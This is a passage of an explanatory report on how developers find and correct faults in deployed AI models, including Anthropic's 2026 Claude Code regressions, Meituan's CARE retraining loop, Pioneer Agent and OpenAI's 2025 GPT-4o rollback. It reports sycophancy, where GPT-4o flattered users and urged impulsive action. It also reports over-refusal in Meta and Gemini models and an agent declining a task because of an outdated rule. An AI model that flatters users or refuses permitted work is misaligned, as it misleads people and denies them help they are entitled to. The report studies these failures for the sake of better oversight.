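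Slow confirmation can also alienate the users who report faults. Fortune (2026) reported that, after another series of complaints that year, Anthropic's slow response was testing the loyalty of the developers who used Claude Code. People who think a company ignores their reports may stop sending them, which would make the next fault harder to find.

### Finding the part at fault

The 2026 complaints were accurate, but retraining would have been the wrong response. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes outside the model's weights:

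- On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which affects how long the model thinks before it answers. Users had complained about long waits, but many then found the answers less intelligent.
- On March 26, it introduced a bug that affected sessions left idle for more than an hour. The software was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, but it did so on every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive.
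- On April 16, it added a system-prompt instruction to keep answers short. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop in performance.

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline in the model. Anthropic restored the higher default, corrected the software and removed the instruction. If it had instead trained the model on complaints about forgetfulness, the model might have learned to work around the bug and kept doing so after engineers fixed the bug.

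Anthropic needed more than a week to confirm the bug because it had passed code reviews and automated tests, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Engineers found the harmful instruction by removing lines from the system prompt and measuring the effect of each removal.

The reference label can also be wrong, for example if Tencent's model marks a blue car that is in the picture but missing from the label. A disagreement between the model and the label therefore only prompts a review. If the label is right, Liang and colleagues keep it and may train the model on that example more often. If the label is wrong, they correct it. If the review doesn't settle the question, they leave the example out of training.

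### Inspecting conversations at Meituan

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that carries out all six steps. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, uses it to improve the customer-service agent for Keeta, its food-delivery business, in seven regions, including Saudi Arabia, Brazil and Hong Kong. The agent looks up orders, issues refunds and passes customers to human staff. It originally ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which Meituan wanted to replace with a cheaper model of its own.

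Meituan trained Gemma-4-31B-IT, an open model with 31 billion parameters, on past customer-service conversations to produce CARE-31B. The new model passed 93.0% of simulated cases, compared with 79.0% for the original Gemma, but it also made more confirmed errors than either Gemma or GPT-5.4. Training on old conversations had taught it the usual procedures but had not prepared it for the situations its own mistakes created. Meituan therefore deployed it to some customers and began training it on its failures.

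An outside frontier model inspects conversations around the clock, so CARE-31B never evaluates its own answers. A screening step gives each finished conversation a suspicion score and records the evidence for it. A low rating, a long chat or repeated requests for a human can raise the score, but none of these is enough to establish an error. The inspecting model cannot see which version wrote the answers or how anyone rated them.

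Close analysis takes a lot of resources, so the software selects only some conversations for it. It selects the most suspicious ones, borderline cases, and a sample of conversations that scored low or belong to rare types. Without this sample, inspection would keep finding the kinds of failure that screening already detects.

The analysis determines what the customer wanted, what the agent did or promised, and whether the agent broke a rule. An independent reviewer then challenges the conclusion. Only a confirmed "bad case" can lead to training. If the evidence is insufficient or the inspection fails, the case counts as neither an error nor a success.

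Jiang and colleagues give two examples from Saudi Arabia on August 1, 2026. In one, a frustrated customer asked about a refund for a cancelled order. The agent never gave the refund's status and showed an order from a different restaurant. This looked like a failure, but the software had not identified the customer's order, and in that case the agent's instructions allowed it only to ask the customer to choose one. The order on the screen was a suggestion awaiting confirmation. The reviewer rejected the first analysis, and a second review classified the agent's behaviour as correct.

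In the other example, a customer had paid for an order that the restaurant never confirmed. The customer named the restaurant, but the agent looked up an older order from another restaurant. When the customer corrected it, the agent acknowledged the correction but displayed the same wrong order again. The reviewer confirmed this as a bad case after an 18.5-minute inspection.

### Separating model errors from other faults

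Even a confirmed failure may not require a change to the model. In the wrong-order case, a software tool had supplied the old order number, so the fault may lie with the tool, with the model for relying on it after the correction, or with both. CARE assigns each failure a cause, and only failures of the model lead to training.

| Cause | Evidence for it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The error recurs with the same instructions and working tools | Train the model |
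| Instructions | The written procedure or prompt is wrong, ambiguous or inconsistent | Rewrite the instructions |
| Tools and surrounding software | A tool returns the wrong data, or a request goes to the wrong place | Repair the software |
| Inspection | The evidence does not support the verdict, or reviewers disagree | Discard the verdict and adjust the inspection |
| Infrastructure | A request times out or a file is missing | Restore the service and draw no conclusion about quality |

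Where possible, CARE replays the conversation several times, changing only the model, the instructions or the tools each time. If the error disappears when only the tool changes, the tool is the likely cause. If replay does not identify the cause, the case stays labeled "unknown" or "several causes". Jiang and colleagues want to avoid teaching the model to compensate for a broken tool, but they do not report how often CARE identifies the right cause.

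### Writing the correct behaviour

When CARE attributes a failure to the model, it looks for the model's first wrong decision and cuts the conversation there. In the wrong-order case, the first mistake came when the agent looked up the old order. If CARE attributed that failure to the model, the training example would contain the conversation only up to the customer naming the right restaurant. A better decision would have led to a different conversation, so the later turns don't show what the agent should do next.

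If the first error came from a tool, CARE sends the case for software repair even when the model also made mistakes later, because the model based those decisions on information that was already wrong.

Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-Sol, then writes the smallest change that would correct the decision. It can see how the conversation ended, but the correction may use only facts the agent had at the time. Suppose a tool reported that a courier had not picked up an order, and the agent told the customer that the restaurant was still preparing the food. The correction can remove that unsupported claim, but it cannot add the order's true status if that became known only later. Otherwise, the agent would learn to assert things it could not know.

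An independent verifier checks that the original decision was the model's fault, that the new decision fixes the error, and that it follows the rules in force when the case occurred. Meituan often revises its procedures, and the model receives the current version with each request. Judging old cases by old rules is meant to teach the model to follow whatever rules it receives instead of memorising one version. The fifth round of training used only 280 corrections because CARE had limited near-identical ones. For example, it typically keeps at most two for a common situation in which a customer repeatedly asks for a human.

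### The model as its own teacher

CARE uses self-distillation, in which a copy of the model acts as its teacher, rather than the usual approach of training the model to reproduce the corrections. Teacher and student start with the same weights and are given the context the agent had in the original conversation, but only the teacher is also given a description of the mistake and the verified correction.

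The student writes a new answer. At each token, the training program compares the student's probabilities with those of the better-informed teacher. If p(v) is the student's probability for a possible next token v, and q(v) is the teacher's, the loss at that position is

max(0, Σ q(v) · log[q(v) / p(v)]),

where the sum covers the 32 tokens that the teacher considers most likely. Training reduces this loss by moving the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

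To simplify, suppose there are only two possible next tokens, one that begins a lookup of the wrong order and one that begins a request to confirm the order. The student gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the teacher, given information about the mistake, gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The loss is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.7), or about 0.79. At a token where that information makes no difference, the two sets of probabilities are the same and the loss is zero. Training therefore concentrates on the decisions that the correction affects.

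The hints that Kleine Buening and colleagues use come straight from users, whereas CARE's have already passed through inspection and verification.

Jiang and colleagues chose not to use customer satisfaction as a reward, because ratings are scarce and may reflect a late courier or bad food. Simulated conversations also have no real customer to rate them.

They compared self-distillation with two common alternatives, using the same 280 corrections and training budget. Ordinary fine-tuning on the corrected answers made the model issue tool calls without stopping, and the model failed a check on a single case. Preference training, which raises the probability of the corrected answer relative to the wrong one, taught the model to hand customers to a human in its first reply. The model then passed only 15.1% of simulated cases, compared with 94.1% after self-distillation.

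Yet the model from preference training had a slightly lower bad-case rate (1.88%) than the model from self-distillation (1.97%). An agent that immediately passes on every customer has few chances to make a mistake. A developer who counted only errors would have chosen an agent that hardly ever solved a problem.

Jiang and colleagues argue that a few hundred examples are too few for methods that train on fixed texts. Fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce every word of each corrected answer, and nothing in the training data preserves its other behaviour. The same method had worked in the initial training with about fifty times as much data. A lower learning rate or a mixture of old and new examples might also have prevented the collapse, so the experiment does not show that small-scale fine-tuning always fails.

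### The release gate

Each new version is tested on 559 simulated cases. The simulated customer knows only what a real customer would know at that point. For example, the customer can deny receiving an order only after learning that the system records it as delivered. A refund counts only if the simulated business system carries it out, whatever the agent tells the customer. To pass, the agent must take the required steps, avoid prohibited ones and reach the right result.

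The outside model then inspects the same conversations for bad cases, including rude or misleading replies that did not affect the result. The two measures count equally in a combined score:

score = ½ · [percentage of cases passed + (100 − percentage of bad cases)].

A new version can replace the previous one only if its score is at least as high. It then serves some customers while GPT-5.4 serves others, and a person must approve the release. The previous version stays available in case something goes wrong.

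The model produced by preference training had a combined score of 56.61, which would have blocked it. The score also allows some trade-offs between the pass rate and the bad-case rate. The fifth round of training lowered the pass rate by 1.07 percentage points and the bad-case rate by 2.14, so about 6 more cases failed and about 12 fewer contained a confirmed error. Whether that is an improvement depends on how serious each kind of failure is, which the score does not measure.

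### Five rounds of correction

Jiang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meituan, built the system they evaluate. The table shows the model after initial training (V0) and after each of the five rounds, which took place between July and October 2026. Satisfaction is the share of four- and five-star ratings, and the last column compares it with GPT-5.4's over the same period.

| Version | Simulated cases passed | Bad cases | Combined score | Satisfaction gap, in points |
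|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.80% | 4.60% | 96.10 | – |
| V0 | 93.00% | 6.42% | 93.29 | −4.57 |
| V1 | 93.12% | 4.35% | 94.39 | −8.02 |
| V2 | 94.58% | 4.72% | 94.93 | −4.87 |
| V3 | 95.30% | 4.47% | 95.42 | −3.13 |
| V4 | 95.17% | 4.11% | 95.53 | +0.34 |
| V5 | 94.10% | 1.97% | 96.07 | +1.73 |

The bad-case rate fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, or from about 36 of the 559 simulated conversations to 11. GPT-5.4 had about 26 bad cases. Nearly all the improvement came in the first and last rounds. From V1 to V4 the count stayed between about 23 and 26, and differences that small could easily be due to chance.

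Meituan chose V5 from four variants of the training method after running all of them on the same test, which may make its result look slightly better than it is. But the other three variants also had fewer bad cases than V4 (between 10 and 16), so the choice of variant does not explain the improvement.

Customer satisfaction rose from 4.6 points below GPT-5.4's to about the same level. The final lead of 1.73 points is not statistically significant, and the p-value of 0.47 suggests a true difference anywhere from about 3 points below to 6 points above. The first round seems to have gone badly with customers, since the gap widened to 8 points even as the bad-case rate fell, although there were few ratings in the early periods. V1, V2 and V3 all served customers while trailing GPT-5.4, so a version did not strictly have to match GPT-5.4 in the live comparison to be released.

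Meituan also changed the software around the model between rounds. It made each change for CARE-31B and GPT-5.4 at the same time, so comparing the two models within a period is fairer than comparing one version with another. A change could still have helped one model more than the other.

### What still comes from outside

CARE-31B provides the failures and acts as its own teacher, but it cannot run this process alone. External frontier models find the errors, identify their causes and write the corrections. Engineers repair the tools and instructions, and a person approves every release. Replacing GPT-5.4 completely would cut the cost of serving each order by 70.5%, excluding the cost of research and extra operations staff.

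Jiang and colleagues use a separate model to inspect CARE-31B's answers because a model that diagnosed its own failures could reinforce its own mistakes. This helps catch errors that CARE-31B would miss, but the inspecting model can miss errors too. If it classifies a certain kind of bad answer as acceptable, CARE will neither correct those answers nor count them as bad cases. Customer ratings might still reveal the problem, but Jiang and colleagues have not yet reported how well the inspection agrees with human judges across the languages the agent uses.

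## Why corrections fall short or overshoot

A correction can fail even after a developer has confirmed the error, traced it to the model and written down the right answer. It may cover too few cases, damage something that worked, change the model's behavior too much, or stay in place after it is no longer needed.

| Failure | What the developer sees afterwards | How to check for it |
|---|---|---|
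| The correction fixes the reported case but not its cause | New reports that differ in detail but have the same root | Test unreported cases that share the suspected cause |
| The correction breaks something else | Complaints about tasks that used to work | Rerun cases that the old version got right |
| The correction goes too far | Complaints of the opposite kind | Test harmless cases that resemble the error |
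| The correction is obsolete or never worked | Often nothing at all | Remove it and see whether the error returns |

### Patching one case at a time

*Position* (Chang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of maintaining a deployed model. The developer can patch each reported error separately, or work out what caused it and train the model on all cases that share that cause. If a self-driving car fails to stop for a fire truck, a patch would add more fire trucks to the training data, while a causal fix would cover any public service vehicle standing in traffic with people nearby.

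The researchers, who work at the chipmaker NVIDIA, assume that there are M situations the model gets wrong. One of the M comes up at random in each round, and if the model still fails at it, the developer's patch works with probability pR. When s failures remain, a round removes one with probability s·pR/M, so the average wait for the next success is M/(s·pR) rounds. Adding up the waits from s = M down to s = 1 gives

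rounds with single patches = (M/pR) · H(M),

where H(M) is the harmonic sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M. If the failures instead fall into K equal groups, each with one cause, and an attempt fixes a whole group with probability pP, then

rounds with causal fixes = (K/pP) · H(K).

Fixing the causes of failures can take fewer rounds than patching failures one by one, even if each causal fix is less likely to work. In a simple model, each round reports one failure at random, and a fix works with probability p. Fixing n equally likely items then takes nH(n)/p rounds on average, where H(n) is the nth harmonic number. If there are 1,000 failures and a patch works 90% of the time, patching them all takes about 8,300 rounds, since H(1000) is about 7.49. If those failures come from 50 equally common causes and a causal fix works only 30% of the time, fixing every cause takes about 750 rounds, since H(50)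 is about 4.50.

The developer can't patch a failure until it appears, and so spends most of the 8,300 rounds waiting. Patching one failure at a time clears the first 500 in about 770 rounds, but the last 10 take about 3,250. Mathematicians call this the coupon collector's problem, after the difficulty of completing a set of cards from random packets.

The difference in repair work is smaller. Each failure needs 1/pR attempts on average, so the developer makes about 1,100 attempts with single patches and 170 with causal fixes. Causal fixes save effort only if each attempt takes less than about 6.7 times as much work as a patch attempt. By the paper's formulas, the backlog of known but unfixed failures peaks at about 40 either way, but with causal fixes it peaks near round 160 instead of round 1,050 and clears much sooner.

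This simplified version of the problem assumes that every failure is equally likely to come up, that each has exactly one cause, and that the model never forgets what it has learned. In real traffic, a few failures usually account for most of the trouble. If 10 of the 1,000 failures made up 90% of cases, a handful of patches would remove most of what users notice, but clearing the other 990 would take about 82,000 rounds.

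The advantage disappears if causal fixes seldom work. In the example, they take more rounds than patching once pP falls below about 2.7%. The advantage also disappears if the failures have little in common. Chang and colleagues say the causal approach becomes close to ordinary patching when every failure has its own cause, but by their formula it does worse. With K = 1,000 and pP at 30%, it needs about 25,000 rounds. They accept that patching may be enough when the possible errors are few and easy to list, and that an urgent failure needs a targeted fix immediately. Their paper contains no experiment, and they leave open how a developer should find the causes.

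### A fire truck and a school bus

Chang and colleagues give the example of a car that hit a parked fire truck in 2023. They say its maker probably patched that case, but the same driving system crashed near a parked school bus in 2025 because the underlying cause remained.

FOX 5 DC's *Feds suspect Tesla that hit fire truck in deadly I-680 crash was on autopilot* reports that, in the first crash, a 2014 Tesla Model S hit a fire truck parked across a California freeway with its lights on, shielding a crew at an earlier accident. The Tesla's driver died. Jalopnik's *Tesla Confirms Automated Driving Systems Were Engaged During Fatal Crash* reports that Tesla later confirmed automated driving was engaged.

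The second event was a test staged by The Dawn Project, which campaigns against Tesla's Full Self-Driving software. Dnistran (2025), in *Tesla Model Y Driving On FSD Knocks Down Kid-Sized Dummies*, describes a new Model Y running this software that drove past a stopped school bus and hit a child-sized dummy in all eight runs. The car braked too late, though some viewers argued that a human driver could not have stopped either. The 2023 crash was part of an investigation of Autopilot, a different Tesla system.

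The US car safety regulator, NHTSA, also diagnosed the Autopilot crashes it investigated differently, finding that the system's controls and warnings were sometimes too weak to keep drivers supervising. Tesla issued a recall to strengthen them, but NHTSA then opened a query into the recall, partly because of crashes that happened after it. The two incidents are therefore poor evidence that a patch for fire trucks left a common cause unfixed.

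Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, made a correction that fell short. Its cars would stop for a school bus, then set off again while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo updated the software on November 17, 2025, and believed its cars now handled such scenes better than human drivers. Yet violations continued in Austin, where the school district had counted 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

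In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents it had identified took place after the software update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The update may still have had an effect. Outsiders cannot compare incident rates without the total number of incidents and the distance driven before and after the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the total is not public and that the query is not a finding. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

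One incident suggests why a software update might not be enough. The US National Transportation Safety Board gives a preliminary account of it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On January 12, a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and prompted a remote human assistant to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Because the car had stopped correctly, training it to recognise school buses better might not have helped. The remedy would also have to address the assistant's answer and how much the car relied on it.

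*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) documents a similar pattern on a small scale. For six weeks, the researcher used AI coding agents to maintain a personal collection of documents and scripts, and recorded 118 failures. The largest group was 48 cases of stale documentation, in which an agent changed one file and left statements about it elsewhere out of date. The researcher added an automatic check for files that had to change together, but wrong counts then appeared in other documents. After the researcher added a check for counts, references to old script names turned up. Each new form appeared within one to nine days of the previous fix, because each check covered one symptom while the files kept changing.

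### When a correction breaks something else

The formulas for patches and causal fixes also assume that repairs never break anything. If each successful patch has a probability q of breaking one case that used to work, and that case then needs repair too, the expected number of rounds is about 1/(1−q) times as large. With q = 0.2, the 8,300 rounds become about 10,400, and the number grows without limit as q approaches 1.

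Training on a narrow set of corrections can do much more damage than this, as the collapsed training runs at Meituan showed. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Fastino Labs that tries to prevent such regressions in small, specialised models. A large language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, runs the process. It groups the deployed model's failures, sets aside those that training can't fix, and writes new test inputs to confirm that each weakness is systematic.

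The agent then builds a training set in which roughly half the examples are correct answers, including corrected failures. A quarter to a third are "hard negatives", inputs that look like a failure but need a different answer. If the deployed model has already had specialised training, the rest come from that earlier training data, to keep the model from forgetting what it learned. Each new version starts from the original base model, so its specialised behaviour depends on the current training set and not on a series of earlier updates.

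To replace the old version, a candidate must normally score at least 96% on the reported failures. It may also get no more than two cases wrong in a sample of cases the old version handled correctly, and no more than two in the previous round's test set. If a candidate fails, the agent tries again or goes back to the best earlier version. Atreja and colleagues chose a fixed number instead of a percentage because a percentage would permit more regressions on a larger test set.

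In one test of the system, a model that sorts customer requests into 30 categories had handled 2,546 of 2,999 requests correctly. After training on 1,254 examples, it got 450 of the 453 earlier failures right, but it got one wrong out of a sample of 198 requests it had previously handled correctly. If that sample was representative, the training would have introduced about 13 errors among the 2,546 earlier successes, a small loss compared with the 450 corrections.

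Atreja and colleagues summarise this as a rise from 84.9% to 99.3%, but 84.9% is the share of all requests that the old model got right, while 99.3% is the share of the old model's failures that the new model fixed. The new model's training data also included corrected versions of those failures, so 99.3% is weak evidence of how it would handle new requests.

The agent tried to fix two of the three remaining failures by adding 17 examples aimed at them and retraining. The score on the failure set fell to 98.5%, or about seven failures instead of three, so the agent went back to the earlier version.

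### Pioneer Agent against naive retraining

Atreja and colleagues also compared the agent with naive retraining, which uses everything in the logs. They simulated three waves of user traffic on seven tasks from public benchmarks, with 15%, 25% and then 40% of the traffic "poisoned". In one poisoned maths problem, "bought" had become "didn't buy" while the recorded answer still assumed a purchase. Naive retraining also trained the model on some of its own mistakes, because about 30% of the noisy failures received no correction.

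The table shows each method's score after training on clean data and after all three waves. Scores are percentages of correct answers, except for the two summary tasks, which use ROUGE-2, a measure of how many word pairs a summary shares with a reference.

| Task | Naive, clean data | Naive, after three waves | Agent, clean data | Agent, best version after three waves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (Qwen3-8B) | 71.6 | 64.7 | 75.9 | 81.2 |
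| School maths (Llama 3.2-3B) | 19.8 | 14.5 | 27.8 | 34.8 |
| Science questions | 52.9 | 55.8 | 74.2 | 78.4 |
| Trivia | 34.0 | 33.1 | 73.5 | 76.1 |
| Python coding | 74.4 | 72.5 | 89.0 | 90.3 |
| News summaries | 10.9 | 6.5 | 38.9 | 43.1 |
| Dialogue summaries | 21.7 | 16.8 | 35.6 | 41.4 |

Naive retraining lowered the score in six of the seven tasks, by at most 6.9 points. The paper's abstract reports a degradation of "up to 43 points", but that is the final gap between naive retraining and the agent on trivia. The gap was already 39.5 points before any poisoned data arrived, so nearly all of it came from how the agent had set up the original training. The agent's scores could hardly have fallen, because the agent kept the previous version whenever a new one scored worse.

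On the maths task with Qwen3-8B, the score under naive retraining fell from 71.6% to 62.6% when only 15% of the traffic was poisoned, then recovered slightly as the poisoned share rose. A developer who waits until bad reports are common may therefore act too late.

In a further test on the same task, every example had a correct answer, including the poisoned ones. On 572 questions, the untrained model scored 56.6%, naive retraining 64.4%, training on clean data alone 71.2% and the agent 72.2%. The last two differ by about six questions, which could easily be chance. Simply leaving out the poisoned examples therefore gives most of the agent's advantage in this test, without its more elaborate selection of training data.

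Repairs outside the model can cause regressions too. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's agents sometimes edited old copies of files, so the researcher added a program that updated the copies in the background. The program kept running while agents worked, set aside their unsaved changes 197 times, and caused some file conflicts mid-task. The researcher then had to add another check to pause it.

### Corrections that go too far

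Pioneer Agent added examples of spam to train a filter that was missing too much of it. The filter then caught more spam but also began to flag legitimate messages, so the agent had to add legitimate messages that looked like spam. Getting both right took three rounds and 55 new examples. In the arithmetic of loops, this kind of overshoot occurs when g is below −1.

Overcorrection in safety training usually shows up as false refusals, in which a model turns down harmless requests. Nie and colleagues report that false refusals in Meta's character chatbots rose above 30% on internal traffic in versions 5 and 6, before the public launch, and blame over-cautious safety tuning. In version 5, the share of answers that broke a character's instructions, which includes refusals to discuss suitable topics, also rose from 17.9% to 22.2%.

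Later rounds reduced false refusals to about 20% on internal traffic by version 15, and from over 20% to under 5% in users' conversations. Meta could make this correction because its annotators were consistently asked whether an answer was a false refusal. Its main response measures do not include the opposite mistake, agreeing to a harmful request, which Meta handled through separate safety checks. A fall in false refusals alone cannot show whether the model has become more accurate or merely more permissive.

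Even a fairly accurate correction can produce many false refusals, because most requests are harmless. Suppose 20 requests in 1,000 are harmful. A safety update cuts the share of these that the model wrongly grants from 20% to 5%, and raises false refusals on the other 980 from 2% to 6%. The model now grants one harmful request instead of four, but refuses about 59 harmless ones instead of 20. The update is worthwhile only if preventing one harmful answer justifies about 13 extra false refusals. Preventing instructions for a weapon may justify that many, while preventing mild swearing may not, so a single level of caution for all topics is likely to be wrong for some of them.

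In February 2024, Google paused its Gemini chatbot's generation of pictures of people after an adjustment overshot. Google had tuned the image generator to show a range of people, but the generator did so even when a request specified a historical setting, and drew Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms. Google said the model had also become more cautious than intended and refused some harmless requests. A test that averaged over all requests could have missed the problem, because the same adjustment could suit a picture of a doctor but not one of a German soldier in 1943.

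Complaints can also lead a company to overcorrect on matters unrelated to safety, as when Anthropic lowered Claude Code's reasoning effort and then had to restore it.

A correction can be too broad and too narrow at the same time. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi wrote a guard program that blocked destructive commands by matching their text. It stopped a harmless edit that only quoted a forbidden command, but missed a real one if the agent typed an extra option in the middle. Making the guard stricter or looser would have worsened one of these errors, so it needed a better way to distinguish dangerous commands from harmless ones. Hard negatives serve the same purpose in training by pairing a case that calls for the correction with a similar one that doesn't.

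### Corrections that outlive their reason

Nobody complains about a correction that has become unnecessary, so it can stay in place indefinitely. To look for such cases, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed five past failures. Each replay used two copies of the files as they stood just before the correction, one unchanged and one with only the correction added, and gave an agent the original task in each. The table shows how often the failure occurred with Claude Sonnet 5.5 in three runs without the correction and three with it.

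| Past failure | Correction | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving outdated counts in documents | Automatic check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 (one run declined) |
| Quoting a decision that a later one had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Using a forbidden dash in a letter | Automatic check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Wiping unsaved notes with a reset command | Guard program | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
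| Greatly overestimating how long a task takes | Written rule | Agent declined the task | Agent declined the task |

Only the outdated counts came back when the correction was missing, but deleting the other corrections would be hasty. In the letter task, both copies still contained a written ban on the dash, so the test covered only the automatic check. In the reset task, the agent never tried the dangerous command, so the guard had nothing to block. The replay of the reversed decision is the clearest sign that a rule is obsolete, because the agent checked the latest entry without being told to. Even there, three runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 63%.

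The original failures also involved other models, mostly from Anthropic's Opus family, so a better model is only one possible reason they did not recur. The reconstructed task may have lacked whatever set off the original mistake.

The rule about time estimates may never have worked. On an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent gave estimates at least twice the actual time in two of three runs without the rule and two of three with it. Sonnet 5.5 declined the task because of another correction, a rule to put off inessential work when a deadline was near. That rule was written for a different situation, but it applied here because the replay used old files with the computer's current date, which made past deadlines look urgent.

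Rules accumulate because adding one is easy and nothing prompts anyone to remove it. The written instructions in this project grew from 4,921 words to 15,122 in six weeks, even though the researcher cut them by a third along the way. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording which model made each rule necessary and, after an upgrade, replaying the failure without the rule. The 30 replays on Sonnet 5.5 took 10 minutes and cost about $3.55.

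A correction in a model's weights is harder to remove because there is no line of text to delete. A developer who retrains from a fixed base model, as Atreja and colleagues do, can leave the old examples out of the next training set. If each version is instead trained from the previous one, the developer has to train against the old correction, and this new training may overshoot too.

### Reports with little effect

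Users may also send reports that the system barely uses. YouTube's "dislike" and "not interested" buttons are an older example from recommendation systems, where the feedback mainly concerns what one person sees. In 2022 Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, audited these buttons with 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension. For a control group, the extension's button sent nothing to YouTube. Compared with that group, "dislike" prevented 12% of unwanted recommendations, "not interested" prevented 11%, and asking YouTube not to recommend a channel prevented 43%.

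A later audit by Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick gave a more favourable result for one of the buttons. They created simulated accounts that watched many videos on one topic and then repeatedly tried to remove it from their recommendations. Pressing "not interested" removed 88% of the topic's recommendations from the homepage on average, but had little effect on those shown beside a video. In their survey of 300 American users, 44% did not know the button existed.

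The audits differ in method, and YouTube may have changed its system between them. A simulated account that has one interest and presses the same button repeatedly sends a much clearer signal than a person who occasionally rejects a video. If discouraged users stop pressing the button, the number of reports falls just as it would after a successful correction.

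## Testing an update before release

Release testing is a developer's last chance to catch a fault before people use the new version and their reactions become data for further training. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update had done well in tests, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because it flattered users, and published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

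### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the update, OpenAI tried to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Testing changes one at a time can miss a fault that appears only when they are combined. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.05 less than a candid one under the old rewards, and each of three changes raises its relative score by 0.02. The flattering answer still scores lower with any one or two of the changes. With all three, it scores 0.01 higher, and training starts to favour flattery.

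Before launch, OpenAI tested the combined model on maths, coding, chat and personality using offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions. Its safety evaluations mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Experienced staff also talked with the model in what the company calls "vibe checks", and a small number of users received it in an A/B test.

The offline scores were generally good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, and OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, discourages it, but no release test measured it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though their concern was more about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the good results and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

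OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, soon admitted that the model "glazes too much", meaning it flatters, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

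In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter of its two accounts, OpenAI blames the shift on giving too much weight to short-term feedback. In the longer one, it calls its explanation an early assessment and says that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI has not compared models trained with and without thumbs ratings, as Meta did for hearts, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown.

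### Faults that users approve of

OpenAI judged its A/B tests by thumbs ratings, which of two answers users preferred, and patterns of use. It had trained the update partly on thumbs ratings, so a rise in those ratings would show that the training had worked as designed, but would be poor evidence that the answers were better. If users like a fault, testing with more users only measures more precisely how much they like it.

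An average can also hide people who dislike the new version intensely. Suppose 60% of users approve of a model's answers. After an update, approval rises to 63% among 98% of users and falls to zero among the other 2%. If everyone rates equally often, the new average is

0.98 × 63% + 0.02 × 0% = 61.7%,

so the update looks like an improvement. The group that loses everything could grow to almost 5% of users before the average fell back to 60%.

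With 12,000 ratings of each version, an A/B test would have about an 80% chance of finding this improvement statistically significant. About 240 of the new version's ratings would come from the unhappy 2%, and the fall in their approval from 60% to zero would be obvious to anyone who looked at those users separately. But it is hard to know which users to separate, because a developer can divide them by country, topic, age or hundreds of other features, and approval will drop by chance in some of the resulting groups.

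Breaking the results down by group doesn't help if the people an update harms are pleased with it. Suppose the 2% are users whose reckless plans the model now encourages, and their approval rises to 70%. The average climbs to 63.1%, and the update looks best in the group where it does the most damage. The developer has to measure something other than approval to find the fault.

OpenAI does not explain why the A/B test missed flattery that became obvious within three days of launch. The difference in scale is one possible reason. If an alarming answer occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a test with 10,000 conversations has about a 90% chance of containing none. If each of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users had one conversation a week, the same kind of answer would occur about 5,000 times a week. Time may have mattered too, since OpenAI admitted that it had not fully considered how people's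 interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

### Checks and their costs

Several checks might have stopped the update or limited its effects.

| Check | What it adds | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A measure that training did not reward | Evidence that approval cannot supply, such as whether advice was sound | Careful human grading is slow, and the measure loses its independence if developers later train on it |
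| A dedicated sycophancy test | A score for the specific fault | Someone has to foresee the fault and keep the test up to date |
| An expert veto | A chance to catch faults that nobody has written a test for | Some good updates are lost, and a few people's taste carries great weight |
| A longer trial | Evidence of whether approval lasts | Useful updates arrive late, and trial users live with any fault for longer |
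| A staged release | Fewer people affected before the fault comes to light | The developer runs two versions at once and launches more slowly |
| A fast rollback | A shorter episode | The old version must stay ready, and users face two sudden changes |

A simple way to test for sycophancy is to ask a model the same question several times, varying only the opinion the user expresses, and count how often the model changes its answer to match. This test is easy to repeat for every candidate version. In addition to measuring user approval, Meta treats an unusually high reward-model score as a warning, and CARE's release gate uses an outside model to look for errors in the candidate's conversations.

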